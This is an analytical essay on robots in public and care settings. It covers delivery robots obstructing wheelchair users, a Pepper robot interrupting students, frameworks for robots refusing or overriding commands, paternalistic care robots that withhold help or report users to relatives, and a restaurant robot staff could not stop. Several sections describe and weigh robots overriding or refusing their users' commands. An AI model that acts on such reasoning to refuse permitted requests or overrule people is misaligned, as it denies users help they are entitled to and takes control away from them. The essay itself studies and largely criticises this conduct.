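*Robots in Organizations* (2008), by Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi, reports fieldwork at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum wards fitted the robot into their routines and social life, while staff on the medical wards resisted it. The medical staff had less tolerance for interruptions, and heavy traffic and clutter in their corridors often got in the robot's way. They also felt that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits to them. These different reactions to the same robot suggest that acceptance depends less on how a robot behaves than on how much spare room and time people have when they encounter it.

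### When stopping blocks the way

Most mobile robots stop when they are uncertain. This is a sensible default, because a stationary robot cannot run anyone over, even when its software predicts poorly. But a stopped robot can still block the way. Suppose a robot 55 cm wide stops in the middle of a kerb ramp 1.2 m wide. That leaves about 32 cm on each side, and the woman's wheelchair is 65 cm wide. Even if the robot keeps to one edge, the gap is exactly 65 cm, with no room for error. A person on foot can step up the kerb beside the ramp, but the woman has to stay in the road.

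The robot may also be waiting for her. If it is programmed to stay still while someone is close, and she can't leave until it moves, both will be stuck. Haben Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, describes a smaller deadlock. She stopped on a pavement with her guide dog, and a delivery robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose. She hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was.

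*Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) includes an account by Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair. On 21 October 2019, she was crossing Forbes Avenue behind a crowd when she saw a robot on the ramp opposite. She assumed it would move before she got there, but when she arrived it was still on the ramp, about three inches from the edge, and the walk signal was ending. She drove up the sloping side of the ramp instead, which jolted her painfully and could have left her chair stuck in the road.

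The university paused its trial of the robots less than two hours after Ackerman complained online. The next day their maker, Starship Technologies, apologised and blamed a mapping error, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The company said its robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp and that it had corrected the map for that crossing. That night, after watching the robot's video, it sent out a new statement without the apology. A spokesman said the video showed Ackerman going "past the robot without stopping" (The Pitt News, 23 October 2019).

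Even if Starship is right that the video shows Ackerman getting past the robot, the robot could still have blocked the ramp. She never denied that she got onto the pavement, but complained that she had to leave the safe route to do it. The company's first explanation also suggests that the robot was waiting at a spot set by its map rather than frozen, in which case better predictions of pedestrians would not have helped. Ackerman doubted that there was any good place for a robot to wait at such a crossing.

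The robots returned four days later. According to TribLive's *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus Friday*, the university said that Starship had changed the robots' routes where necessary to leave more space at crossings, and that people would supervise the new tests.

### A robot that yielded the wrong way

On 12 September 2025, a delivery robot in West Hollywood obstructed a man while trying to give way to him. Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter behind the robot, which kept swerving into his path. When he accelerated to get around it, the robot stopped and he ran into it. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), he said the robot then backed into him. He also said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since the collision.

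Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) includes a response from the robot's operator, Serve Robotics. The company said that a system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". Serve said the robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which the company called its "fail-safe state". Serve expressed regret and promised improvements.

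Serve did not explain how the yielding went wrong, but the robot and the rider may have done what two people in a corridor often do, each moving aside in the same direction. If the robot predicts that the scooter will pass on the left, it moves right. If the rider has already chosen the right, the robot is now in front of him. He steers left, but the robot now predicts that he will pass on the right, so it moves left as well. Each correction is reasonable, but the robot keeps blocking the path he has just chosen. Chaney said the movements "seemed really intentional", and from a scooter it would be hard to tell failed attempts to yield from deliberate blocking.

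The stop then made things worse. If someone is riding a scooter at 1.5 m/s one metre behind a robot that stops dead, and takes a second to react, they will hit the robot before they begin to brake. A full stop protects people in front of the robot, but it can endanger people following it or passing close by. The robot would be safer for them if it slowed down gradually or kept to a straight line.

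### A whole fleet at once

On 31 August 2026, a woman out running in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots blocking a pavement. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) and ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reported the response from Coco, the robots' operator. The company said a "sidewalk deployment error" had made several robots change routes simultaneously as they left their station for the day. It apologised, said it had cleared the robots within minutes, and added safeguards against a repeat.

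Neither report mentions anyone who was unable to pass, so this was a less serious obstruction than the one in Pittsburgh. But it shows a risk that individual couriers, who make their mistakes separately, don't pose. Robots that share software or a dispatcher can all make the same mistake at once, and several together may fill a pavement where a pedestrian could usually get around one.

### What the reports can show

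These cases show that such obstructions happen, and the companies' replies suggest that the causes included a wrong map, a yielding rule that backfired and a routing error. To estimate how often they happen, one would also need to know how many trips the robots made without trouble.

Even a count of trips could make obstruction look rarer than it is for wheelchair users. In October 2019, when Starship was testing about 25 robots in Pittsburgh, at least three wheelchair users said that one had blocked them. Ackerman was one of the three. Heather Tomko told The Pitt News that she had been unable to get past a robot on the same day, and The Spoon's *Starship's Robots Pulled from University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident* mentions Alisa Grishman, who was blocked earlier that month. Suppose each robot made ten trips a day for two weeks. That would be 3 incidents in 3,500 trips, or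 less than 0.1 per cent. But most trips never involve a wheelchair user. If one in a hundred did, the robots would have met wheelchair users on only 35 trips and blocked them on nearly 9 per cent of those. These trip figures are invented, but they show how a company could truthfully call obstruction very rare while wheelchair users found it common.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. Dramatic videos spread widely, so the public may overestimate the danger. But some incidents may have gone unreported, because people who complain can face abuse. Chaney received death threats after his video, and Ackerman said abusive comments made her feel unsafe on her own campus. The companies are best placed to determine the number, because their robots carry cameras and follow recorded routes.

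### Who has to make room

Some US laws give delivery robots strong rights to use the pavement. Bennett and colleagues describe a law that Pennsylvania passed in October 2020, a year after Ackerman's encounter. It allows robots of up to 550 pounds and classes them as pedestrians, which lets their operators sue property owners over impassable pavements. When a legislator raised Ackerman's case at a hearing, the response was that the state hoped local authorities would ask companies for plans to keep accessible routes clear, but those authorities had no power to overrule the state law.

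Chicago has kept more control. About 100 robots operate there, all belonging to Coco or Serve, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The programme will end in May 2027 unless the City Council renews it, and the city has added a robot category to 311, its non-emergency complaint line. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, argues that the robots make the city safer because each delivery replaces a car trip. If he is right, the robots mainly benefit people on the road, while the burden falls on pedestrians.

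A complaint line helps a city spot patterns, but it can't get a robot off a ramp before the traffic lights change. In Disability Rights Advocates' *Lane v. City of Chicago*, a class action over the city's pavements and kerb ramps, the plaintiffs object to Chicago's reliance on complaints and point to thousands of 311 requests for pavement inspections that went unresolved for years. Robots make poor pavements worse, because a wheelchair user who has only one usable ramp at a corner can't choose another when a robot is on it.

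Injured people have a more familiar legal route. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (July 2026) reported that a parking attendant at Arizona State University was suing Starship for product liability and negligence, alleging that one of its robots had backed into her and knocked her down. Someone who only had to wait in the road has no injury to sue over, even though she was obstructed more completely than the attendant.

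Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are also considering whether operators should share data or pay fees that would fund better pavements. If the fee were charged per trip, the city would know how many trips the robots make.

People can block robots too. In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, after she stood in front of a delivery robot and refused to move. She was protesting the loss of delivery jobs, and she plans to contest the charge of disorderly conduct. Her case differs from Ackerman's because she blocked the robot on purpose and disobeyed a police order. But in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, Wilkins (2026) reasonably asks who is responsible for keeping public pavements clear if private robots need them clear to work.

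### Robots that interrupt

In a conversation, too, only one party can speak at a time. People use grammar, tone of voice and gaze to judge whether a speaker has finished. Many talking robots use a simpler rule, called a silence threshold, and take their turn once nobody has spoken for a set time.

Suppose the limit on silence is 10 seconds. A woman who says "I think we should" and then needs 12 seconds to find the rest of her sentence will lose her turn. A limit of 15 seconds would let her finish, but someone who had already finished and wanted an answer would have to wait 15 seconds. The timer can't distinguish between the two silences, so any single limit will be too short for some people or too long for others.

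*The Impact of Conversational Delivery Styles on Perceived Autonomy during Collaborative Ideation* (Seo, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, describes a study in which forty students worked in pairs for 12 minutes to think of ways to improve campus life. Pepper, a humanoid robot, sat between them and contributed ideas from a small language model. It spoke when someone said "Pepper" or "robot", after ten seconds of silence, every three minutes, and whenever the software classified the pair as struggling, based on their pauses.

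Ten pairs had an assertive robot, instructed to be direct, pushy and quick to intervene. The other ten had a supportive robot, which was instructed to be warm, encouraging and patient, and spoke more slowly and quietly. Seo expected directness to threaten people's sense of autonomy and warmth to protect it.

Instead, people felt more controlled or pressured with the supportive robot, which scored 2.43 on a five-point scale of frustrated autonomy, compared with 2.03 for the assertive one. The two groups hardly differed in satisfaction with their autonomy or in the number of ideas they produced. Seo attributes the higher frustration to pairs with the supportive robot talking more slowly and pausing for longer, which set off the timer. In one session a student said "what do you think about" and stopped to think, and the robot broke in with "I understand your concern". The instruction to be patient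 didn't prevent this, because the timer controlled when the robot spoke and the language model chose only the words.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The difference in frustration was borderline significant (p = 0.050), and the calculation treated the 40 students as independent although each pair had shared a session, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is. The robots also differed in wording, speed and volume, but used the same silence threshold. Seo gives examples of interruptions but no count for each group. An experiment would have to keep the wording the same and vary the threshold to show that timing matters more than warmth, as the thesis concludes.

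Although the students with the assertive robot were less frustrated, Seo observed that they became more passive and let the robot set the direction, while the supportive robot mostly built on the students' own ideas. The assertive robot may have influenced what students decided to say, and the supportive one sometimes stopped them from saying it. A questionnaire about feeling pressured is more likely to detect that students were stopped from speaking than that their decisions were influenced.

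The students could at least talk over the robot or tell it to drop the subject. A nursing-home resident with aphasia might need more than ten seconds for many of her sentences, and a robot with this timer would keep answering before she finished. Seo recommends software that adapts its timing to the speaker. A simpler solution is to let the robot speak only when someone calls on it, but in this system Pepper's name was one of the words that prompted it to reply, and several students used the name when they told it to stop or change the subject.

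## When a robot refuses or overrides on purpose

Pepper cut the students off because a timer ran out, not because of anything they had said. A robot may also interpret a command correctly and still refuse it, because its designers want it to refuse some commands. Hardly anyone objects to all such refusals. If a tired man tells a kitchen robot to put a metal pan in the microwave when he means the oven, he will be glad that it refuses. People disagree about which commands a robot should refuse, and about whether the person should be able to insist.

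### Five tests for accepting a command

In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed that a robot should put each command through five tests before accepting it. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, explain them:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do the task?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can it do the task now, given its other goals?
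4. Role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Permissibility: would the task break a norm, such as a rule against damaging property?

When a robot refuses, it can give the failed test as its reason. If it doesn't know how to make tea, the person can teach it, and if its arm is charging, she can wait. If the robot just stood still, she would have to guess why. Briggs and colleagues illustrate this with a rewritten Isaac Asimov story in which an engineer sends a robot to collect selenium from a place with caustic vapours. In their version, the robot objects that the vapours will damage it, which prompts the engineer to add that people may die without the selenium, and the robot goes.

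The tests of knowledge, capacity and timing cause little dispute, because a robot that accepts a task and then fails at it helps nobody. The role test can do people more harm. Briggs and colleagues give as one example of a mistake a care-home robot that follows a resident to her room when she asks for help, although it was supposed to stay in the common area. Leaving may deprive other residents of help, but if the robot refuses, she has to find someone else because of a rota she didn't write. The robot would do better to ask whether her need is urgent before applying the rota.

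A robot's refusal can also lead people to give up on an order they could have insisted on. In an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, participants told a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to knock down towers of coloured drinks cans, including a red one they had just seen it finish building. When they told it to knock down the red tower, it protested, and if they kept ordering it to, it acted distressed. It would have obeyed after three repeated requests, but in this and similar experiments about a third to a half of participants ended the task before then. The effect also appeared with a robot that did not look human, with text instead of speech, and when a different robot had built the tower.

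Briggs and colleagues find this encouraging, because it suggests that people will listen when a robot objects on moral grounds. But it also suggests that people will listen even when the objection is weak. The tower was unimportant, and a hidden operator controlled the robot, which made no moral judgement. If a care robot protested like this when asked to fetch biscuits, many users might give up, even though it would have obeyed a second request.

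### Disobeying for the sake of the person's goal

Trainers teach guide dogs intelligent disobedience, which means refusing a command that would put the handler in danger. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) proposed building a robot that could do the same. They point out that only about 2 per cent of blind people work with a guide dog, and that breeding, training and placing one costs over $50,000.

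Mirsky and Stone divide the robot's reasoning into five steps. Suppose a blind woman on her way to a pharmacy wants to cross a road and says "hop up", the command that urges a stalled guide dog forward, when a car she hasn't noticed is approaching. The robot has standing aims, such as keeping her safe, which they call global objectives. It works out her local objective, reaching the pharmacy. In plan recognition, it infers that she means to get there by crossing here. A consistency check shows that her plan conflicts with her safety. In the last step, mediation, the robot decides how to handle the conflict, and might wait for the car to pass or lead her to another crossing.

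Mirsky and Stone do not count a wheelchair that automatically stops short of a wall as disobeying in this sense, because it does not reason about the driver's goal. A robot that knows the goal can suggest another way to reach it, so the person loses less when it refuses.

They also want the robot to make the final decision in certain dangerous situations, and accept that it will need some force to hold the handler back. A pull that stops a heavy man might knock over a frail woman, so they would adapt the force to each person. They acknowledge that this power may conflict with respect for the handler's autonomy, and that it makes the designers accountable for the robot's decisions.

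*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the idea to commands that are safe in themselves. A guide robot might detect that the next turn is harmless but that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, and it could propose a different street straight away. This is more helpful than refusing at the kerb, but the robot has to guess where she is going. If she stops at a bakery before the crossing one time in three, a third of the robot's warnings will be about a crossing she was never going to reach. A spoken suggestion delays her only a moment, whereas a robot that silently took the other street would keep her from the bakery.

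Mirsky recommends, as a safeguard, that human designers keep ultimate control over the thresholds at which a robot disobeys. This may prevent a robot from disobeying too freely, but it gives the handler no power of her own, and the designer won't be there to help her when the robot disobeys at the kerb.

### Which refusals the person may reverse

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should always give reasons for a refusal, and that people should be able to overrule at least some refusals. They describe a life-cycle for each command, in which the robot checks, in order, whether the task is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it breaks any norms, and whether it fits in efficiently with the robot's other duties. If the command fails a check, the robot refuses and explains why. The person can contest the refusal, and the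 robot then reconsiders the command. To force it to comply, she has to show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result.

Whether she may do so depends on the reason for the refusal:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user reverse it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
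| It is unsafe for the robot | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The user can accept a risk to herself but not to a bystander. This distinction is sensible, but Slavkovik and colleagues do not apply it to their own example of a robot guide dog. A blind owner tells the robot to go when the light is green, but a driver is running the red light. They say the owner should not be able to insist, because obeying would cause serious harm to her or someone else. Yet she is most at risk, and according to the table she may reverse a refusal made for her own safety.

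A better way to reconcile the two is to ask what the owner knows, because she can't accept the risk of a car she hasn't noticed. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. Another way is to treat the car as a danger to other people, since the driver might swerve into someone. But almost any hazard in a street puts others at some risk, so users would lose nearly all their power to reverse refusals outdoors.

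The robot could therefore refuse outright while she is unaware of the car, tell her about it, and then let her decide. At 50 km/h, a car 30 metres away arrives in about two seconds, which leaves no time to discuss liability, but the refusal only has to last until the car has passed. The example and the table are consistent if the table adds the condition that the user knows the risk and the example adds a time limit on the refusal.

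Slavkovik and colleagues' argument for letting users accept risks has a similar flaw. They mention a surgeon who wants to use a risky technique that a medical robot refuses to carry out. The surgeon is the user, but the patient bears the risk, so by their own table the surgeon could not insist. Whether the surgeon can insist should depend on whether the patient has agreed.

In the table, users also have more power over some serious refusals than over trivial ones. A passenger could make a robot taxi do an illegal U-turn by accepting liability. But if a cleaning robot declined to mop up a spill because another robot was due to clean that floor later, the user could insist only in an emergency. Yet Slavkovik and colleagues rank the spill as the case where disagreeing with the robot is most acceptable. Someone who uses a walking frame may have to stay in her room until the other robot comes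 if the floor outside her door is wet.

### The cost of false alarms

However well these rules are drawn, people will also have to deal with refusals that were mistaken from the start. Suppose a woman gives her guide robot 1,000 "go" commands, of which 5 are unsafe. The robot's detector catches 95 per cent of the unsafe commands and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. On average, this gives

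correct refusals = 0.95 × 5 = 4.75

mistaken refusals = 0.05 × 995 = 49.75

About 91 per cent of the refusals are mistaken. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are so many safe commands that the small fraction wrongly refused far outnumbers the unsafe ones. If she listens carefully for traffic before she says "go", fewer of her commands will be unsafe and an even larger share of the refusals will be mistaken. If 50 of the 1,000 commands were unsafe, only half of the refusals would be mistaken.

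At a kerb, this may still be worthwhile. The robot holds her back needlessly about ten times for every time it keeps her from walking in front of a car. If each delay lasts ten seconds, she loses less than two minutes for each danger avoided. In a kitchen, a detector with the same error rates might leave her without a drink ten times for each spill it prevented.

The robot may protect her less if she can override it. If nine in ten refusals have been pointless, she will reasonably expect the next one to be pointless too. If she comes to override 90 per cent of them without checking, the robot will protect her from fewer than one of the five dangers, instead of nearly all of them. The robot can help by giving a reason she can check, such as a car coming from the left, so that she can stop and listen for it.

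A designer could also make the robot check twice and refuse only if both checks find a danger. If the checks' errors were independent, about 64 per cent of the refusals would be correct, but the robot would miss one danger in ten instead of one in twenty. In practice, the improvement would be smaller, because low sun that causes a camera error in the first check will probably cause the same error a second later.

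False alarms also weaken Slavkovik and colleagues' suggestion that a robot could learn when to consider refusing. It would examine a random selection of commands to find the situations, tasks and users that tend to give it grounds for refusal. With the error rates above, nine in ten of those grounds would be mistaken. If the checks went wrong more often for people with slurred speech, the robot would learn to question their commands more than other people's.

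### When an obedient robot does worse

The case for disobedience isn't limited to emergencies. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed a robot that can either follow each order or do what it infers the person would prefer. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. They define the benefit of letting the robot use its judgement as

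autonomy advantage = expected value of the robot's choice − expected value of following the order

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of what her orders reveal, its advantage is never negative. It is positive unless she always gives the best order.

For example, suppose the right drink is worth 10 points to the woman in the wheelchair and a wrong one is worth 4. One time in ten she mixes up her words and asks for the wrong one. An obedient robot averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points, and a robot that always correctly infers what she wants averages 10. But a robot that misjudges her wishes two times in ten averages only 8.8, so overriding her requests helps only if the robot is wrong less often than she is.

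The proof also requires the robot's model to include everything the person cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed from the model some of the features her preferences depended on. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

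The woman's mug shows how a missing feature can have this effect. Suppose the robot compares drinking vessels only by size and distance. The glass is large and close, the cup is small and far away, and the mug is exactly halfway between them in both respects. She should want the glass if she prefers large or close vessels, and the cup if she prefers small or distant ones. No combination of these preferences ranks the mug above both, so the robot will treat her request for the mug as a mistake, however often she repeats it. If its model also included handles, her request would make sense.

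Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect features missing from its model. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

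A robot will also give this woman's orders little weight if it starts with assumptions about what older people want and estimates that she often gives the wrong order. It will follow its assumptions instead. Milli and colleagues show that a simpler robot, which looks only for the preferences that best explain her orders, acts the same whatever its estimate of her error rate. This would help people whose physical frailty others mistake for confusion, an error that worried Collopy.

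They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. However, their calculation counts only results and leaves out any dislike she has of being overruled. In the drinks example, correcting an order gains her 6 points, so if she minds the correction by more than that, she is better off with the obedient robot. Someone who has mixed up two words will probably be glad of the correction, but someone who knows that a drink is bad for her and wants it anyway may not be.

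### Withholding help for someone's own good

It would be paternalism for a robot to refuse someone a drink for the sake of her health. It is less clear whether a guide robot is paternalistic when it stops its handler from stepping in front of a car, because she may have chosen the robot partly for this purpose and so agreed to the interference in advance.

The robot described by Sharkey and Sharkey, which refuses other tasks until the patient has taken her medicine, is a much clearer case. It would otherwise fetch her book, but it uses her dependence to put pressure on her, and the pressure is greatest on people who can do least for themselves. Defending this on the grounds that the medicine may give her more years in which to read, and that she can end the dispute at any time by taking it, would also justify withholding almost anything from her. The robot also may not know why she refuses.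 If she has forgotten the tablet, a reminder is enough. If it makes her ill, or if she has decided to stop treatment, she should talk to a doctor, and withholding the book doesn't help her do that.

Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, argues that the robot being developed by ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project, should not act paternalistically without human supervision. The robot is meant for older people who live at home and can make their own decisions. It would fetch things, call relatives, lead exercises and collect information about the user's health.

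Liedo argues, in part, that the users are competent adults, so others should presume that they can decide about their own well-being. She also thinks that a robot should not interfere in some cases where a person could. If a man keeps adding salt to his food against medical advice, for example, his daughter might be justified in taking the salt away. Liedo cites Tsung-Hsing Ho's argument that such an act requires a certain kind of relationship. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but it is less clear that a stranger in the street may do so, even for the same reason. A robot cannot have the necessary relationship with its user. It also doesn't need to settle the matter, because relatives and health workers can still do so.

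Ho's argument is persuasive about salt, but it does not extend to emergencies. A stranger may pull someone out of the path of a bus without knowing them. The argument therefore counts against robots that interfere to prevent slow harms, when there is time to involve someone who knows the user, but it does not settle what robots should do about sudden harms.

People with dementia are a harder case. Liedo says that someone who loses the capacity to decide would no longer be a suitable user of this type of robot. That keeps her argument simple, but it would mean taking the robot away just when the person needs more help. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* warns that people often dismiss what someone with dementia says or does as a symptom, when it may be an attempt to express a wish. It recommends that users should always be able to start or stop a robot's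 help, for example with a button or a spoken command, but acknowledges that some users may lack the skills to do this.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, suggest a less coercive response to refused medicine than withholding the patient's book. They want patients, carers and other stakeholders to write rules of the form "when A then B unless C". In their example, when a user refuses a non-critical medicine, the robot does not give it to her. If she has refused a set number of times, the robot reports this to a human supervisor.

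The right limit on refusals depends on how often the medicine is due and which medicine it is. With a limit of three, someone who refuses a daily tablet will have missed three days before anyone hears of it, while someone who refuses one due every six hours will be reported the same day. Townsend and colleagues contrast insulin, which people with diabetes need routinely, with a vitamin tablet. Refusing insulin is a strong reason to call someone quickly, but it doesn't by itself give the robot a right to override the refusal, since competent patients may refuse even vital treatment. Townsend and colleagues also admit that their method cannot guarantee that the stakeholders will think of every exception.

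### When the robot acts for a relative

A robot that reports to a human may end up serving that human's wishes. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) describes a hypothetical older woman, María, who lives alone and has had a stroke. Her son Matthew lives several hours away and worries that she will have another. She refuses to have a nurse or move into assisted living, and she also doesn't want the robot he then offers her, which would monitor her health and send him alerts.

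If Matthew imposes the robot on her, or if it alerts him without her consent, Ghosh and colleagues call this robot-mediated paternalism. They define this as an action involving a robot that is meant to benefit the user when she either does not know its aim or does not want it. They say "mediated" because the robot has no intentions of its own, and they want people to judge its behaviour together with the human decisions that produced it.

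This case tests the exception in Liedo's position. She allows robots to take part in paternalistic acts by humans if those acts meet the ethical standards for humans. Matthew is María's son, so he may have the relationship that Ho's argument requires, and the robot would only be carrying out his decision. If that is enough, the exception could permit most of what the rule was supposed to prevent.

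But a relationship justifies interference partly because it lets the other person respond. If Matthew were in the room, María could tell him that she had sat down on the floor to look for an earring, and he would stop worrying. An automatic alert alarms him without giving her a chance to explain. If the robot asked María first and told her what it was about to send, she would at least have that chance.

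Relational autonomy, which Vallès-Peris and colleagues used to interpret the feeding trial in Barcelona, can support arguments for or against interfering with a person's decision. Liedo argues that not every interference with someone's will overrides her autonomy, because people often reach their own decisions with help from others they trust. María might talk to her son and agree to alerts about falls but not about missed meals. But a relative could also use the idea to present his own wishes as part of her autonomy. Ghosh and colleagues ask what should happen if María and Matthew can't agree, but leave the question open. It is safer to read relational autonomy as letting others help a person decide without entitling them to decide for her.

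Ghosh and colleagues also ask whether Matthew is overprotective because his mother is now disabled. They call paternalism ableist when its only justification is the person's disability. One way to check for this is to compare María with someone who takes a similar risk by choice. A woman of her age who rides a motorcycle also risks a serious accident, but her son probably wouldn't install a robot to report on her.

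Even if Matthew never misuses the robot, his power over it may matter. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024) draw on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination in *Social Assistive Robotics*. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. If Matthew can change the robot's settings from his phone, María depends on his goodwill even while the robot does everything she asks. Her freedom in this sense depends on who controls the settings as well as how often the robot refuses.

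Pareto and Coeckelbergh also discuss adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the limits placed on them. Someone whose robot keeps refusing to bring biscuits may stop asking for them and eventually stop wanting them. The robot's log would show fewer refusals, which a researcher might mistake for a sign that the person and the robot were getting on well.

### What people accept

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, presented conflicts like María's to 123 people in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The participants were older people, relatives and friends who cared for them, and paid carers. In one scenario, Marie, who is 78, has to move around for her leg ulcers to heal. She ignores her robot's prompts to walk to the window and has it bring her drinks, although her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen with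 it. In another, Louis resists his family's attempts to program his robot to tell them when he falls.

Participants mostly favoured persuasion, negotiation and compromise. They tended to agree that autonomy often comes before other values, except in certain cases involving safety. They also thought it mattered what the user and the provider would have agreed before the robot arrived. Such an agreement could help Marie, who might accept in advance that the robot would fetch drinks only in the evening. But she can't know how this will feel on a day when her leg hurts, so she would also need a way to change the agreement.

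Draper and Sorell had already argued that autonomy should come first. They did not show participants their framework, which makes the agreement more convincing. But they coded the English transcripts themselves and looked for the six values they had proposed, so the support for their view is less independent than it seems.

In an online questionnaire, 223 people in the United States (after exclusions) read about Annie, a patient who refuses her medicine, and eight illnesses she might develop as a result, ranging from trivial to severe. They chose which of 12 responses by a care robot were permissible. Six of the responses affected Annie's privacy and six her autonomy.

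Respondents accepted repeated requests and rejected physical restraint. They also agreed that for the three most severe illnesses, the robot could record her refusal and inform a doctor or someone she trusted. For the four mildest, they rejected most restrictions on her freedom. They were more divided about such restrictions when the illness was severe, and about informing others when it was mild. These answers fit the rule Townsend and colleagues suggest better than the behavior of the robot that withholds the book.

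More than 75 per cent of respondents agreed on about half of the 96 combinations of illness and response, which is a weak basis for fixed rules. Even if 80 per cent of people accept a rule, the robot's patient may be among the 20 per cent who don't. The respondents' median age was 34 and the oldest was 67, so few were likely to need a care robot soon. Designers can use a survey like this to rule out behaviour that almost everyone rejects, such as restraint, but not as a substitute for Annie's own consent.

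People's views also depend on who owns the robot. Robohub, a robotics website, ran a poll about a care robot whose user asks for something unhealthy. In one case the user is an alcoholic, and in the other a man who has had a stroke asks for junk food against his doctor's advice. Among the 325 responses, ownership of the robot made a significant difference to people's attitudes in both cases, though the sample was not representative. If owners have more say over what a robot does, a person whose robot belongs to a hospital, an insurer or a son has less control than someone who could afford to buy one.

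The wording of a refusal also affects how people take it. In an experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, 58 people watched videos of a board game player making an improper request to the robot Pepper while the opponent was out of the room. The player asked Pepper either for a hint or to check the opponent's wallet for money. Pepper responded with a rebuke or with a mild question, such as whether the player should really be asking that. Viewers found the rebuke far too harsh for the request for a hint, and liked the robot less for it. They found the mild question somewhat too soft for the request about the wallet.

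In both cases the player was trying to wrong somebody else. Jack wrongs nobody by asking for junk food, so a rebuke would probably seem even more out of place, although the experiment did not test this. Briggs and colleagues also cite evidence that a robot that asks for clarification of an immoral request, instead of rejecting it, may do harm by influencing the people who hear it. That supports a plain refusal when someone asks a robot to steal, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse when the only person at risk is the one asking. Asking Jack "Your doctor advised against this. Do you still want it?" would leave the decision with him.

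## When people cannot stop the robot or switch it off

People need a way to stop a robot that is already moving, whatever its designers decide about refusals. A video that spread in March 2026 shows three restaurant workers struggling to stop one, although the robot's owner said it was working properly.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

A small humanoid robot entertained diners at a branch of Haidilao, a Chinese hot-pot chain, in Cupertino, California. It said hello, gave high-fives and danced, but did not serve food. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video that a customer posted online. The robot waved its arms and kicked while diners laughed and filmed it. When it came too close to a table, its hands hit the tabletop and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried to pull it away and could not. Two more came to help,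 but the robot kept marching on the spot while they held it. Staff finally deactivated it, and it froze in the middle of a move.

According to Futurism, one of the three held the robot by the back of the neck while using her phone, presumably to find the controls. All three had to duck its arms. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* mentions a remote control instead of a phone. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying before breaking out in dance* reports that the robot continued for another minute after its hand landed in the condiments.

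eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) reports that Haidilao told NBC News the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". The company said that the dance was preprogrammed, that staff had moved the robot closer to the table at a guest's request, and that the lack of space had affected its movements. But an employee told the Mercury News that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space" and that the only damage was a few spilled sauces, according to The Daily Beast.

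Both accounts can be true. The guest's request would explain where the robot stood, and the wrong button would explain why it danced so vigorously. But neither explains why three people took so long to stop the robot after they had decided to.

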